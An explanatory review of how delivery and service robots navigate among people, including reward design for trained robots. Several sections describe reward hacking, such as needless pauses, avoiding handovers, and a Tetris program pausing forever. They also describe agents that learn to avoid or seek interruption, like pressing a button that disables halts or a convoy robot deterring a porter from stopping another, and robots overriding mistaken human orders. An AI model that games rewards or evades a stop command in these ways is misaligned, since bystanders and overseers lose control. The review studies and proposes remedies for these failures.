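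If a robot can't get out of a bystander's way, the bystander needs to be able to reach an operator. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes operators in Seoul who followed delivery robots with controllers but wore casual clothes to blend in, and who hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders. This made the robots look more autonomous, but a person whose way was blocked couldn't tell whom to ask.

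### When disobedience might help

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make a formal case against obeying every order. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability of ordering action *a* is proportional to

exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*)

where *Q*(*a*) is how good the action would be for that person and *β* is how error-prone they are. Suppose delivering a bin now is worth 2 points more than waiting, and *β* is 2. If those are the only options, the person will still tell the robot to wait 27% of the time.

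A robot that has inferred a person's preferences from past orders can correct some of that person's mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a wrong order.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left something out disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. If the bin robot's model leaves out wet floors, it may treat a porter's "wait" as a mistake even though the porter has seen a spill round the corner.

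Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this fault. The robot starts by obeying every order (the first ten in their simulations). For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence of the person's preferences. With an adequate model, the calculated action nearly always matches the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

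Other researchers have looked for ways to guarantee that people can interrupt a machine whatever it has inferred, a property called *safe interruptibility*. That guarantee is worth having for the bin robot because people in a corridor have different interests, whereas the model by Milli and colleagues contains only one person, whose interests the robot shares. A robot could correctly infer that its owner wants fast deliveries, ignore a stranger's "stop" and still do well by the model's measure. Who gives the order also matters in their example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The bin robot can use inference to interpret a co-worker's vague request, but a stop command should take effect whatever the robot infers.

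### People who move, see or react differently

Norms that work for most people may not work for others. Viewers in the Mines study understood Spot's pointing arm, but a blind pedestrian can't see it, and a deaf pedestrian won't hear a robot call out. Francis and colleagues recognise that people with different abilities may need different accommodations, but their framework doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

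To treat people fairly, a robot's route planner should limit the delay or detour it imposes on any one person, as well as minimising the total. Suppose a route saves 100 walkers half a second each but delays one wheelchair user by 30 seconds. The total delay falls by 20 seconds, so a planner that only minimises the total will choose that route, and may choose it every day.

The robot can't reliably tell who finds it hard to move aside. A white cane may be visible, but poor balance or slow reactions often aren't. Trying to diagnose disabilities from camera images would also be intrusive. The robot should plan its path as if no one will make room until they visibly do, even if this takes a few seconds longer.

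Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in Seoul and found that pedestrians usually stepped aside, slowed or changed direction while the robot kept going. They call this pattern "robot privilege" and say it depends on people "quick enough to move, aware enough to notice, or deferential enough to yield". One robot honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, but another time a robot silently went round a barking dog. The fieldwork can't show how common each kind of encounter is elsewhere, but the example of the dog shows that the robots could sometimes have gone round people.

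People's willingness to step aside doesn't show that they accept the robot's priority. They may simply be wary of a machine they don't understand.

### Whether the robot should be there

Even a robot that always yields takes up part of the pavement. Pedestrians have to make room for a delivery to someone else, whereas people in a hospital may depend on the robot's deliveries themselves. A street delivery may not matter much even to the business sending it. One salad shop owner told Cheon and Shin that the shop took part mainly for promotion.

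Companies can reply that cyclists and street vendors also use pavements, often for profit. But people can negotiate with a vendor, and a human courier can adapt. A leaflet distributor in Seoul said of a robot, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." Better navigation could remove that difference, but it would not settle how much of the pavement robots should occupy.

In Seoul, the government had exempted the robots from traffic and data privacy rules that would otherwise have kept them off the streets. Passers-by had no say in the terms of each encounter, so a city has to consider their interests earlier, when it decides how many robots to allow, on which pavements and at what hours. Some shop owners in Seoul already set their own limit by refusing robot orders at the busiest times.

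## How rewards can teach a robot to avoid people or to wait needlessly

A norm such as "people go first" affects a robot trained by trial and error only if the reward reflects it. An engineer has to express the norm in numbers, and the robot then learns whatever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the engineer intended it. Near people, this can go wrong in two main ways. In an *avoidance hack*, the robot scores well by keeping away from people, or from tasks near them, instead of behaving well around them. In a *deference hack*, it stops or gives way because this scores well, although no person benefits.

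### The usual terms

A typical reward for social navigation has the terms already described for the bin robot (goal, collisions and closeness) and also discourages delay in some way. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple version. The robot gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. If the gap *d* to the nearest person is under 0.2 metres, it receives −0.1 + *d*/2 at that step, so it loses 0.05 at a gap of 0.1 metres. Everything else scores zero.

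Later work has stayed close to this design. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) keeps the same values for the goal and collisions, and a mild penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of a person. Its evaluation, however, counts any approach within 0.5 metres as discomfort. A robot that passes someone at 0.3 metres therefore gets no penalty for closeness in training, even though the evaluation counts the pass as discomfort.

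Three papers from the second half of 2026 show how much the numbers in rewards vary: *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, and *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* by Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon.

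| Reward | Goal | Hitting a person | Closeness | Fixed cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | −0.25 | Up to −0.1 per step, within 0.2 m | None |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | 1 | −0.5 | Up to −0.1 per second, within 0.2 m | None |
| *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* | 5 | −5 | None | −0.01 per step |
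| Soualhi and colleagues | 10 | −10 | −15 times the change in a closeness score | None |

Only the ratios between the numbers in a reward function matter, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The collision penalty is a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal in the first function and equal to it in the last two. The three newer functions also reward the robot for progress towards its goal. These progress rewards add up to about the same total on any route, so they do little to favour a short route over a long one.

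When a reward function has no fixed time penalty, a *discount* usually penalizes delay by shrinking rewards that arrive later. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, if the robot's preferred speed is 1 m/s, each second of delay reduces the remaining value of reaching the goal by 10%, so a five-second wait reduces it by 41%.

A steep discount can also make waiting score better than moving. A goal 40 seconds away is worth only 0.015 points at the start, while an immediate collision subtracts 0.25. A robot that never sets off scores zero. If a collision ends the run, setting off has a lower expected score than waiting once the risk of an early collision exceeds about 6%. With the goal 8 seconds away, the risk would have to exceed 63%. The simulated robot had to travel only about 8 metres, so its goal was rarely 40 seconds away, but the same reward could make a robot far too cautious in a long hospital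 corridor.

### When the detour pays more

An invented example shows how an avoidance hack can arise from reasonable-looking numbers. Suppose the bin robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 for each second it takes. The corridor takes 20 seconds, 3 of them near a person, and an empty detour takes 40. If each second of closeness costs *p* points, the two routes are worth

corridor: 10 − 2 − 3*p* = 8 − 3*p*

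detour: 10 − 4 = 6

With *p* at 0.3, the corridor is worth 7.1 and the robot takes it. Once *p* exceeds 0.67, the detour is worth more, so the robot travels twice as far to avoid passing one person. It would score very well on the usual measures, because it would have no collisions and would not disturb anyone's personal space, but the people waiting for the bins would wait longer.

A smaller penalty is enough to make the robot avoid people when its task requires getting close to them. Suppose the robot can either hand a bin to a porter, which takes 20 seconds, including 10 close to the porter, or leave it in an empty storeroom, which takes 40 seconds and earns the same reward for delivery. The handover is worth 8 − 10*p* and the storeroom delivery 6, so the robot prefers the storeroom once *p* exceeds 0.2. A penalty of 0.3, mild enough for passing people in the corridor, would therefore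 teach it to avoid handovers. None of the four published rewards distinguishes a porter who wants a bin from a stranger who wants to get past.

Crowds have a similar effect if the robot is penalized for each person nearby. With *p* at only 0.1 per person per second, the robot loses 0.3 points when it passes one person for 3 seconds, but 2.1 when it passes seven. The corridor is then worth 5.9, just less than the detour. Going round a crowd may be sensible, but an engineer who chose *p* with one person in mind didn't decide how large a crowd the robot should avoid.

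### When the pause pays more

Now suppose the engineer adds a bonus of 0.8 points whenever the robot pauses for 5 seconds near a person, to make it courteous. The robot loses 0.5 points for the time each pause takes, so its net gain is 0.3 points. It scores highest by pausing for everyone, including a colleague who is working beside the wall and doesn't need the space. It also raises its score by going out of its way to find someone to pause for, as long as the detour takes less than 3 seconds.

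If the same person can trigger the bonus repeatedly, the robot would earn more by pausing many times before it completes the delivery, which would look extremely polite to an observer. In a run limited to ten minutes, it could drive for 20 seconds and pause 116 times, earning 34.8 points on top of the 8 for the delivery.

The robot doesn't need the bonus for pauses that help. If waiting 5 seconds lets the person go by and avoids 3 seconds of closeness, then with *p* at 0.3 the robot saves 0.9 points and loses 0.5 to the delay. A bonus below 0.5 wouldn't give useless pauses a net gain in points, but it would still make the robot wait when the benefit to the person is too small to justify the delay.

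Small reward terms added for smooth driving can also favour waiting in the wrong place. The reward in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* subtracts 0.05 times the robot's speed at each step when it reverses. The robot loses 0.01 per step by standing still and 0.0225 by reversing at 0.25 m/s, not counting the temporary loss of progress. A robot blocking a doorway would therefore lose less by staying there than by backing out, unless the reward counted the delay to the person.

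### When people stop the robot

The robot can learn to avoid people even if it loses no points for being close to them. Suppose *p* is zero, but in half the runs through the corridor a person stops the robot permanently after 10 seconds. Those runs score −1 and the others score 8, so the corridor's average is 3.5, which is less than the detour's 6. The detour would still score higher if people stopped the robot in only a quarter of the runs. Short interruptions matter much less. If people paused the robot in half the runs, each pause would have to last more than 40 seconds before the detour became the better choice.

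A robot can also learn to seek interruption. If a locked door makes the delivery impossible, the robot keeps losing 0.1 points every second until someone switches it off. It can therefore score higher by driving up to someone who is likely to press the button.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep a robot from learning either behavior. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

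"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy with another, such as one that always stops. Roughly, a robot is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. It obeys each stop but doesn't change its plans to avoid or provoke the next one.

### Why Q-learning ignores a stop and Sarsa doesn't

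Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Two classic methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is the discount and *s*′ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the best action available in *s*′, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action *a*′ that the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced that action.

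Ignoring the discount, the robot has lost 1 point by the halfway mark of the corridor. Driving on from there is worth 9 points, and halting for good is worth 0. A Q-learning robot values the corridor at −1 + 9 = 8, because driving on is the best action at that point, so it keeps using the corridor. A Sarsa robot averages in the forced halts, gets −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and learns to take the detour. Orseau and Armstrong prove in general that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. During an interruption, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

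*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in a toy warehouse where a robot had a 50% chance of being halted in a narrow corridor, but could take a longer path over a button that disabled the halts. Robots trained with A2C, a policy-training method, learned to press the button, while those trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow passed only because the programmers recorded the action forced on it, not the one it had chosen. If a real robot logs "drove on" when a safety controller had cut the motors, Q-learning treats driving on as failing half the time. The value of driving on then falls to 4.5, so the robot takes the detour.

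Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning ignores changes to the robot's own actions but learns from events in its surroundings. Pressing the stop button can count as a change to the robot's actions, but a person standing in the way is part of its surroundings, so safe interruptibility doesn't stop a robot from learning to avoid people who block it. In all 100 training runs of one of their toy tests, ordinary Sarsa chose an unsupervised task worth 1 point, although doing the supervised task properly would have earned 2.

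Much of the recent work on navigation uses neither method. The policies in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* and those of Soualhi and colleagues were trained with PPO, which, like A2C, adjusts the policy directly. Leike and colleagues note that such methods are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this. The risk arises only if the training data include interruptions. A policy trained entirely in a simulator without a stop button never encounters them, but it does if a company retrains it on records from a real hospital.

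Learning that ignores interruptions also has a drawback. If porters keep stopping the robot in one corridor because it blocks beds there, it should learn to take another route. A safely interruptible robot won't learn this from being stopped, so the engineer has to add a penalty for blocking beds to the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. Their guarantees also require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which is hardly acceptable around patients.

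When several robots learn in the same building, one may learn to behave in a way that discourages people from interrupting another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. The car behind learns to follow so closely that the passenger is afraid to brake, even though the brake still works. Similarly, if two bin robots drive in convoy, the second could learn to follow so closely that a porter is afraid to stop the first. The paper shows that robots can avoid learning this if they can detect each other's interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their training.

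### How simulated people distort learning

A sound reward can still produce bad behavior if the people in the simulator don't act like real people. Many simulators move people with a rule called ORCA, in which everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, the simulated people either reacted to the robot as they did to each other or didn't react to it at all.

Suppose the bin robot loses 20 points for a collision and 0.5 points for waiting 5 seconds while a person passes. Driving straight at people then scores better than waiting as long as fewer than one in 40 fail to dodge. If simulated people always dodge, the robot learns to push through. In a hospital where one visitor in ten doesn't dodge, pushing through would lose an average of 2 points per encounter, four times as much as waiting. The certified stop should prevent most of the collisions, but the robot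 would keep braking hard in front of people.

A robot can instead learn to wait needlessly if simulated people never react to it. In the earlier example, a row of people crosses a hall with gaps slightly too narrow for the robot. The robot loses 20 points each time it tries to pass between them but only 6 for standing still for a minute, so it learns to wait. If it never starts to move, it won't discover that real people might make room. Replaying recordings of real crowds in the simulator has the same flaw, because the recorded people can't respond to a robot that wasn't there.

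A robot doesn't always freeze when people don't react to it. In the invisible setting, the best policies of Chen and colleagues completed all 500 test runs. The crowd was sparse, with about one person per 10 square metres, so there was nearly always a way round. The hand-written ORCA planner failed badly in the same setting because it relied on people doing their share of the avoiding. A robot is most likely to learn to freeze where it can pass only if somebody makes room.

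Soualhi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that trained policies are fairly robust to the choice of simulator, including one that moves people by "social forces". But simulated people usually move out of one another's way under both movement rules, so switching between the two is a weak test of how the policies handle people who don't.

The simulated robot can be unrealistic too. In *KinematicRL*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that most simulators for this work let the robot change speed instantly, which no real robot can do. Training this way gives the policy no incentive to slow down early, because the simulated robot can always stop at the last moment.

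### How cautious trained robots are

The clearest recent evidence that a reward can make a robot too cautious comes from Soualhi and colleagues. Their closeness score combines Hall's four zones, and the reward penalizes the robot when the score rises and gives back the same amount when it falls. Because later rewards are discounted, an amount given back 20 steps later offsets only about 82% of the penalty, which leaves the robot with a net penalty for having been close.

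In a simulated corridor, a weight of 15 raised the robot's average closest distance to people in successful runs from under 0.2 metres to about 0.7 with each of two neural networks. The success rate rose from 72% to 74% with one network and from 60% to 80% with the other, and trips took one to two seconds longer. In a second layout, where people crossed a circle, larger weights kept the robot further from people. But when the weight was too large, the robot succeeded less often because it avoided narrow gaps it could have used.

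Comfort scores alone would have hidden this failure. Soualhi and colleagues sensibly calculate their social measures only from successful runs, because a run cut short by a collision distorts them. A run in which the robot waits until time runs out is therefore counted as a timeout but left out of the comfort scores. At the weight of 15, the robots still failed mainly by hitting people, with collisions in 10% to 23% of runs and timeouts in no more than 3%.

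The incentive to freeze is stronger in much denser crowds. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated 11 to 21 people in a space 3 metres square. They warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, and that penalties for closeness, added up over many neighbours, can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Their reward therefore penalises closeness less as the crowd gets denser.

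With 21 people, more than in any training run, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs. Without the adjustment for density, the rate was 80%, about the same as with no closeness term. The robot stood nearly still less than 1% of the time, while the ORCA planner froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it had everyone's exact position and speed. So training can produce a robot that freezes less than a hand-written planner. The comparison of rewards counted only successful runs without collisions, so it doesn't show how much freezing each penalty caused.

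### What has happened outside the arithmetic

Software agents have learned tricks similar to the needless pauses. Orseau and Armstrong cite a program by Murphy that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In a toy boat race, both agents that Leike and colleagues tested kept collecting points instead of finishing. Agents have also learned to avoid interruption in toy worlds, and to be too cautious in simulated crowds when the penalty for getting close to people was heavy. Four other cases are derived only from invented numbers: the robot that skips handovers, the robot that seeks out people to pause for, the convoy, and the robot that pushes through because simulated people always dodged.

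Real robots have stopped needlessly, as they did at the airport and on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh, but none of these cases has been traced to a reward. The trained arms that halted too cautiously near simulated hands may have learned to hesitate from their demonstrations instead. A bystander cannot tell whether a robot has stopped because of a wrong map, a frozen planner or a bonus for pausing, and only the first two can be fixed without retraining the robot.

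## Training and testing for the right behaviour

Retraining removes a hack only if the new reward function no longer rewards it. Engineers can change what is rewarded by setting a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it, by penalising the robot only for trouble it causes, or by correcting how it learns from interruptions and bonuses. They can also use people's behaviour or judgements as the standard. Each of these remedies leaves some hack possible, so the robot still needs tests designed to catch hacks.

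### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty puts a price on closeness, and the engineer has to guess the right price. In *constrained learning*, the engineer instead sets how much harm is acceptable, and the training program finds the price. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. Let *J*(*π*) be the average reward of policy *π*, *K*(*π*) its average cost in harm, and *d* the limit. The program looks for the policy with the highest *J* whose *K* is no more than *d*, usually by solving

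max over *π*, min over *μ* ≥ 0, of *J*(*π*) − *μ*(*K*(*π*) − *d*)

The multiplier *μ* sets how heavily harm counts against the policy. The program alternates between improving the policy with *μ* fixed and adjusting *μ*, which tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit on harm and fall while the policy stays within it.

In the corridor example, the robot is close to a person for 3 seconds when it passes them. If the limit is 3 seconds per trip, the corridor route is within it, so *μ* falls to zero and the robot takes the corridor. If the limit is 2 seconds, *μ* settles at 0.67, the penalty at which the corridor and the detour are worth the same. The robot then takes the corridor on two trips out of three, which averages 2 seconds of closeness per trip. It still spends the full 3 seconds close to each person it passes, because the limit applies to the average and not to each encounter.

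The robot can also keep using the avoidance hack under the 2-second limit. Handing a bin to a porter requires being close to them for 10 seconds, so the robot would hand over one bin in five and leave the rest in the storeroom. The limit must not count closeness that somebody wants. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) offers a model for this. Its robot follows one person through a crowd, with separate limits on straying from that person, getting close to other people and getting close to obstacles.

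In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a buffer around each person's predicted path, made it wider where recent predictions had been poor, and limited the robot's total intrusion into these buffers over a run. They explain that a limit on collisions alone works poorly because a collision ends the run, so the robot gets a single signal at the end and can't easily tell which earlier move caused it. In a standard crowd simulation, the robot reached its goal in 96.93% of runs, with 4.5 times fewer collisions than the best earlier learned method. They also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot in sparse and dense crowds and found it polite and safe.

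A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies any limit on harm, so only the reward for deliveries keeps it working. If the limit is too strict, the multiplier on harm, *μ*, can grow until that reward hardly counts. *CoopUQ* (2026) caps *μ* at 5, where harm gets five-sixths of the weight in each update and the reward one-sixth. The cap preserves some incentive to finish the task, but once *μ* reaches it, the limit is only a heavy penalty again and the robot may exceed it. Soualhi and colleagues rightly note that a penalty only encourages good behaviour, but a limit on average harm doesn't guarantee it either, so the separate safety stop still has to guarantee it.

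### Charging only for the delay the robot causes

Closeness is a poor stand-in for harm, since a porter taking a bin is close to the robot and pleased about it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed measuring the harm more directly. Their car minimises

own cost + *λ* · max(0, *H* − *H*₀)

where *H* is the other driver's cost given what the car does and *H*₀ is what that driver's cost would otherwise have been. If the car charged itself for all of *H*, it would pay for inconvenience it hadn't caused, which Sun and colleagues warn could make it too cautious. The "max" means that it earns nothing for making the driver better off, so it has no reason to go looking for people to help.

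For the bin robot, *H*₀ can be the time the person would have needed if the robot hadn't been there. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for each second it delays a person, the same as for each second of its own time. The other rewards stay as before, with no penalty for closeness. The delays in the table are invented.

| Situation | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Passing someone who loses 0.5 s | Corridor: 7.95 | Detour: 6 |
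| A porter wants a bin | Handover: 8 | Storeroom: 6 |
| A colleague is working beside the wall | Drive past: 8 | Pause for 5 s: 7.5 |
| Driving on would cost a person 6 s | Drive on: 7.4 | Pause for 5 s: 7.5 |
| A bed needs the doorway the robot is in | Stay, delaying the bed 30 s: 5 | Back out, costing the robot 10 s and the bed 5 s: 6.5 |

The robot now takes the corridor, hands over the bin, pauses only when pausing saves more time than it takes, and leaves the doorway. These choices are fairly robust. A second of a person's time would have to count 40 times as much as a second of the robot's before the robot should take the detour to avoid delaying the person by half a second.

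The choice of *H*₀ strongly affects how the robot behaves. Sun and colleagues compared three versions, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as it was. In a simulated junction where a human driver wanted to turn right in front of the car, the first two versions made the car slow down and let the driver go. With the third, the car went first, because a driver facing a car that keeps its speed would have had to wait anyway. A robot trained with the third version could learn to approach every junction fast, because making people wait would then count as normal.

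Courtesy to one person can inconvenience someone else. In another simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. It backed up to block the car behind it so that the oncoming driver could get through undisturbed. The courtesy term counted only the effect on the oncoming driver, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to many people at once remains difficult. They tested the idea on simulated cars and on recordings of 153 lane changes on a Californian motorway. With the courtesy term, the model reproduced the human drivers' paths more closely, which suggests that people already drive somewhat like this.

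Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to real robots in *SACSoN*. They trained a network to predict where a nearby pedestrian would walk, given the robot's next movements. They then penalised the robot's policy for the difference between the pedestrian's predicted path under the robot's actual plan and the path predicted if the robot stopped to give way. In 15 runs through real buildings, the robot always reached its goal and collided with pedestrians once. A version without the social terms reached 80% of its goals and had 20 such collisions. Seventeen people, mostly students, rated the new policy higher on all four questions.

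Training also penalised the robot for entering personal space, so the comparison doesn't show how much the predicted difference contributed. The predicted-difference term also doesn't prevent the deference hack. Its baseline is a stopped robot, so stopping always scores zero, the best possible score, even on an access ramp. Hirose and colleagues mention the robot's complete absence as a possible alternative baseline, which would be better for robots that can block people.

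Even with that baseline, the reward doesn't penalise a frightening pass that causes no delay. If the robot brushes past at full speed and the person neither slows nor turns, *H* equals *H*₀, so the reward still needs a limit on speed near people.

### Keeping interruptions out of the estimate

The delay penalty doesn't stop a robot from learning to avoid people who switch it off. The remedy is safe interruptibility, which Q-learning can provide. El Mhamdi and colleagues specify that people may interrupt the robot more and more often as training goes on, but not every time, or it never learns what would have happened without the interruption. If somebody always halts the robot halfway down the corridor, it has no experience from which to estimate the value of the second half.

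Engineers who retrain a robot on hospital records face a practical version of this problem. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs and the corridor is busy on 50 of them. A quiet run is worth 8 points. A busy run takes 10 seconds longer and is worth 7. People permanently stop the robot on 40 of the busy runs and on none of the quiet ones.

- If the program counts the stopped runs at −1 each, the corridor averages 4.3 points and the robot switches to the detour.
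- If the program deletes the stopped runs, the average is 7.8. This is too high, because all of the deleted runs were busy ones.
- If the program keeps each stopped run up to the stop and fills in the rest from the busy runs that finished, the average is 7.5, which is what the robot would have earned without interruptions.

Estimating the rest of an interrupted run as though nobody had stopped the robot also removes its reason to seek interruption. A robot facing a locked door can no longer limit its losses by driving up to someone who will switch it off, because the estimate includes the losses it would have had if left running.

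If people stopped the robot because it was blocking beds, the delay charge can teach it to avoid the corridor now that the stops no longer do. Suppose a trip through the corridor delays beds by 25 seconds on average. The charge deducts 2.5 points, which lowers the corridor's value to 5.5, less than the detour's, so the robot takes the detour. Because it avoids the corridor only to avoid delaying beds, it will return if the beds take another route, however often people press the button.

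### Bonuses that cancel out

An engineer may still want to reward good moves as they happen, because a robot learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a trip. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The engineer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and pays the robot

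*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

whenever it moves from *s* to *s*′, where *γ* is the discount. Over a whole trip, the intermediate potentials cancel and only the first and last remain. A robot that goes round in a circle gains nothing.

The courtesy bonus from the previous section gave the robot 0.8 points for every pause near a person, which made it worth pausing 116 times. If being paused near a person instead has a potential of 0.8, the robot gains 0.8 points when it stops and loses 0.8 when it moves again. It still loses 0.5 points for the 5-second pause, so a needless pause lowers its total score. The potential must be zero at the end of the run, or the robot could keep the bonus by still being paused when time runs out.

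Because of the same cancellation, these bonuses don't change which behaviour is best. They only help the robot find it sooner, so they can't make a robot courteous if the rest of the reward doesn't. If the rest of the reward favours the detour, adding the bonuses won't change that.

Zhang and colleagues used such a potential for their robot in dense crowds. The potential rises as the robot nears its goal and falls as the robot gets close to people. They caution that the 1999 guarantee assumes a robot that observes everything relevant. Their robot sees only part of the crowd, while the simulator calculates the potential from the whole crowd. They therefore treat the bonus as a training aid. They tested it only in simulation, so it is still unknown whether it helps a robot among real people.

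### Copying people and learning from video

With all of these methods, the engineer must still decide what counts as harm. A robot might instead copy people, who already know how to pass one another. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* tried this with videos of walking tours in cities around the world. The team used 33.8 hours of video to identify where a robot could travel and which paths the pedestrians took. A simulated robot could then move freely through each scene while the recorded people walked as they had in the video.

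A policy trained only to imitate the person holding the camera reached its goal in 55.3% of 2,155 new scenes and hit pedestrians in 32.1%. A policy trained by trial and error reached its goal in 91.4% of the same scenes and hit pedestrians in 4.4%. Imitating first and then learning by trial and error gave 90.0% success, so the demonstrations didn't improve the success rate. Imitation alone probably did worse partly because the policy never practises recovering from its own mistakes. People's paths also don't always suit a robot's body. When the simulated robot followed the camera's path, it failed by colliding in more than a quarter of the scenes.

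The reward contains no term for comfortable distance. When the team added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone, success fell to 85.0%, pedestrian collisions rose to 11.5%, and the robot spent more time within 1.2 metres of people. But Soualhi and colleagues found that a closeness term raised success in their corridor, so the result may depend on the size of the penalty or on the simulated people.

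The videos also offer some evidence of how simulated people distort learning. The team trained one version of the policy with simulated pedestrians who move out of the way, instead of the recorded ones. In the original scenes, where nobody moves for the robot, this version hit pedestrians in 21.1% of runs. This would make sense if it had learned to keep going and rely on people to move. But it also hit more people than the video-trained policy when the pedestrians did react, so that habit can't be the whole explanation.

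The video-trained policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real four-legged robot, compared with 8 of 20 for a standard planner. Each trial was a scripted encounter on a route of 8 to 10 metres, and success meant reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 0.3 metres of a person. A person might still find a pass at 0.35 metres too close. The training also covers only people walking to a destination, not anyone who wants to reach a bin or the stop button.

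### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

People can also judge behaviour that they couldn't easily demonstrate. In preference learning, raters compare two clips of a robot, and a program fits a reward *W* that predicts their choices. A second round of training raises this reward while keeping the policy close to an earlier one. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the resulting policy for a choice between two actions. If the earlier policy stopped for people with probability *f*, the new one stops with probability

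*f* exp(*γW*ₛ) / (*f* exp(*γW*ₛ) + (1 − *f*) exp(*γW*₉))

where *W*ₛ and *W*₉ are the fitted rewards for stopping and going on, and *γ* here sets how hard the training pushes.

Suppose 73% of raters prefer the clip of the robot stopping. Under the usual model of such choices, this makes *W*ₛ one point higher than *W*₉. If the earlier policy stopped half the time, the new one stops 73% of the time with *γ* at 1 and 98% of the time with *γ* at 4. Strong training therefore turns a moderate preference among raters into a policy that almost always stops, even for the quarter of people who would rather the robot kept moving.

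The choice of raters matters even more. Online viewers liked a robot that stopped, but most people who met one in a corridor did not, so training on preferences collected from video could teach the robot the deference hack. The raters should be people who have just met the robot in a corridor, along with some who were waiting for its delivery. Brennan and colleagues discuss the method for language models, which don't physically block people.

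### Language models as advisers and reward writers

A vision-language model may recognise that a person pushing a bed needs the whole corridor, but it is too slow to steer the robot. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast trained policy to drive and calls a vision-language model only after people have come close. The model takes a coloured depth image and returns a short plan of moves. This raised the success rate from the best earlier figure of 52% to 70% in one set of simulated buildings, and from 59% to 62% in another.

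The simulator paused during each call to the model, which took about 2.4 seconds. With more realistic timing in the second set of buildings, success fell from 62% to 57% of runs and collisions with people rose from 34% to 40%. Both figures are slightly worse than those of the best earlier method, so the advantage there depended on pausing the pedestrians during calls. Increasing the trigger distance from 0.8 to 0.9 metres, so that the robot consulted the model sooner, tripled the number of calls and lowered the success rate.

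Distance is also a doubtful sign of a hard case, since the robot needs advice about a bed long before it is within a metre of the bed. A robot with an avoidance hack would almost never ask for advice, because it would keep everyone outside the distance that triggers a request. Ahmadi and colleagues demonstrated the system on a Mirokaï service robot, using motion capture to track people, but they give no success rate for the demonstration.

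Language models can also write the reward itself. In Zhao, Hua and colleagues' *EvoNav* (2026), a model writes reward functions as short programs and revises them over many rounds. Checks on recorded paths, which need little computation, remove poor candidates before the computationally intensive training begins. Compared with a hand-written reward for the same network, the final reward raised success in a crowd simulation from 89.4% to 93.2% and cut collisions from 7.9% to 4.5%.

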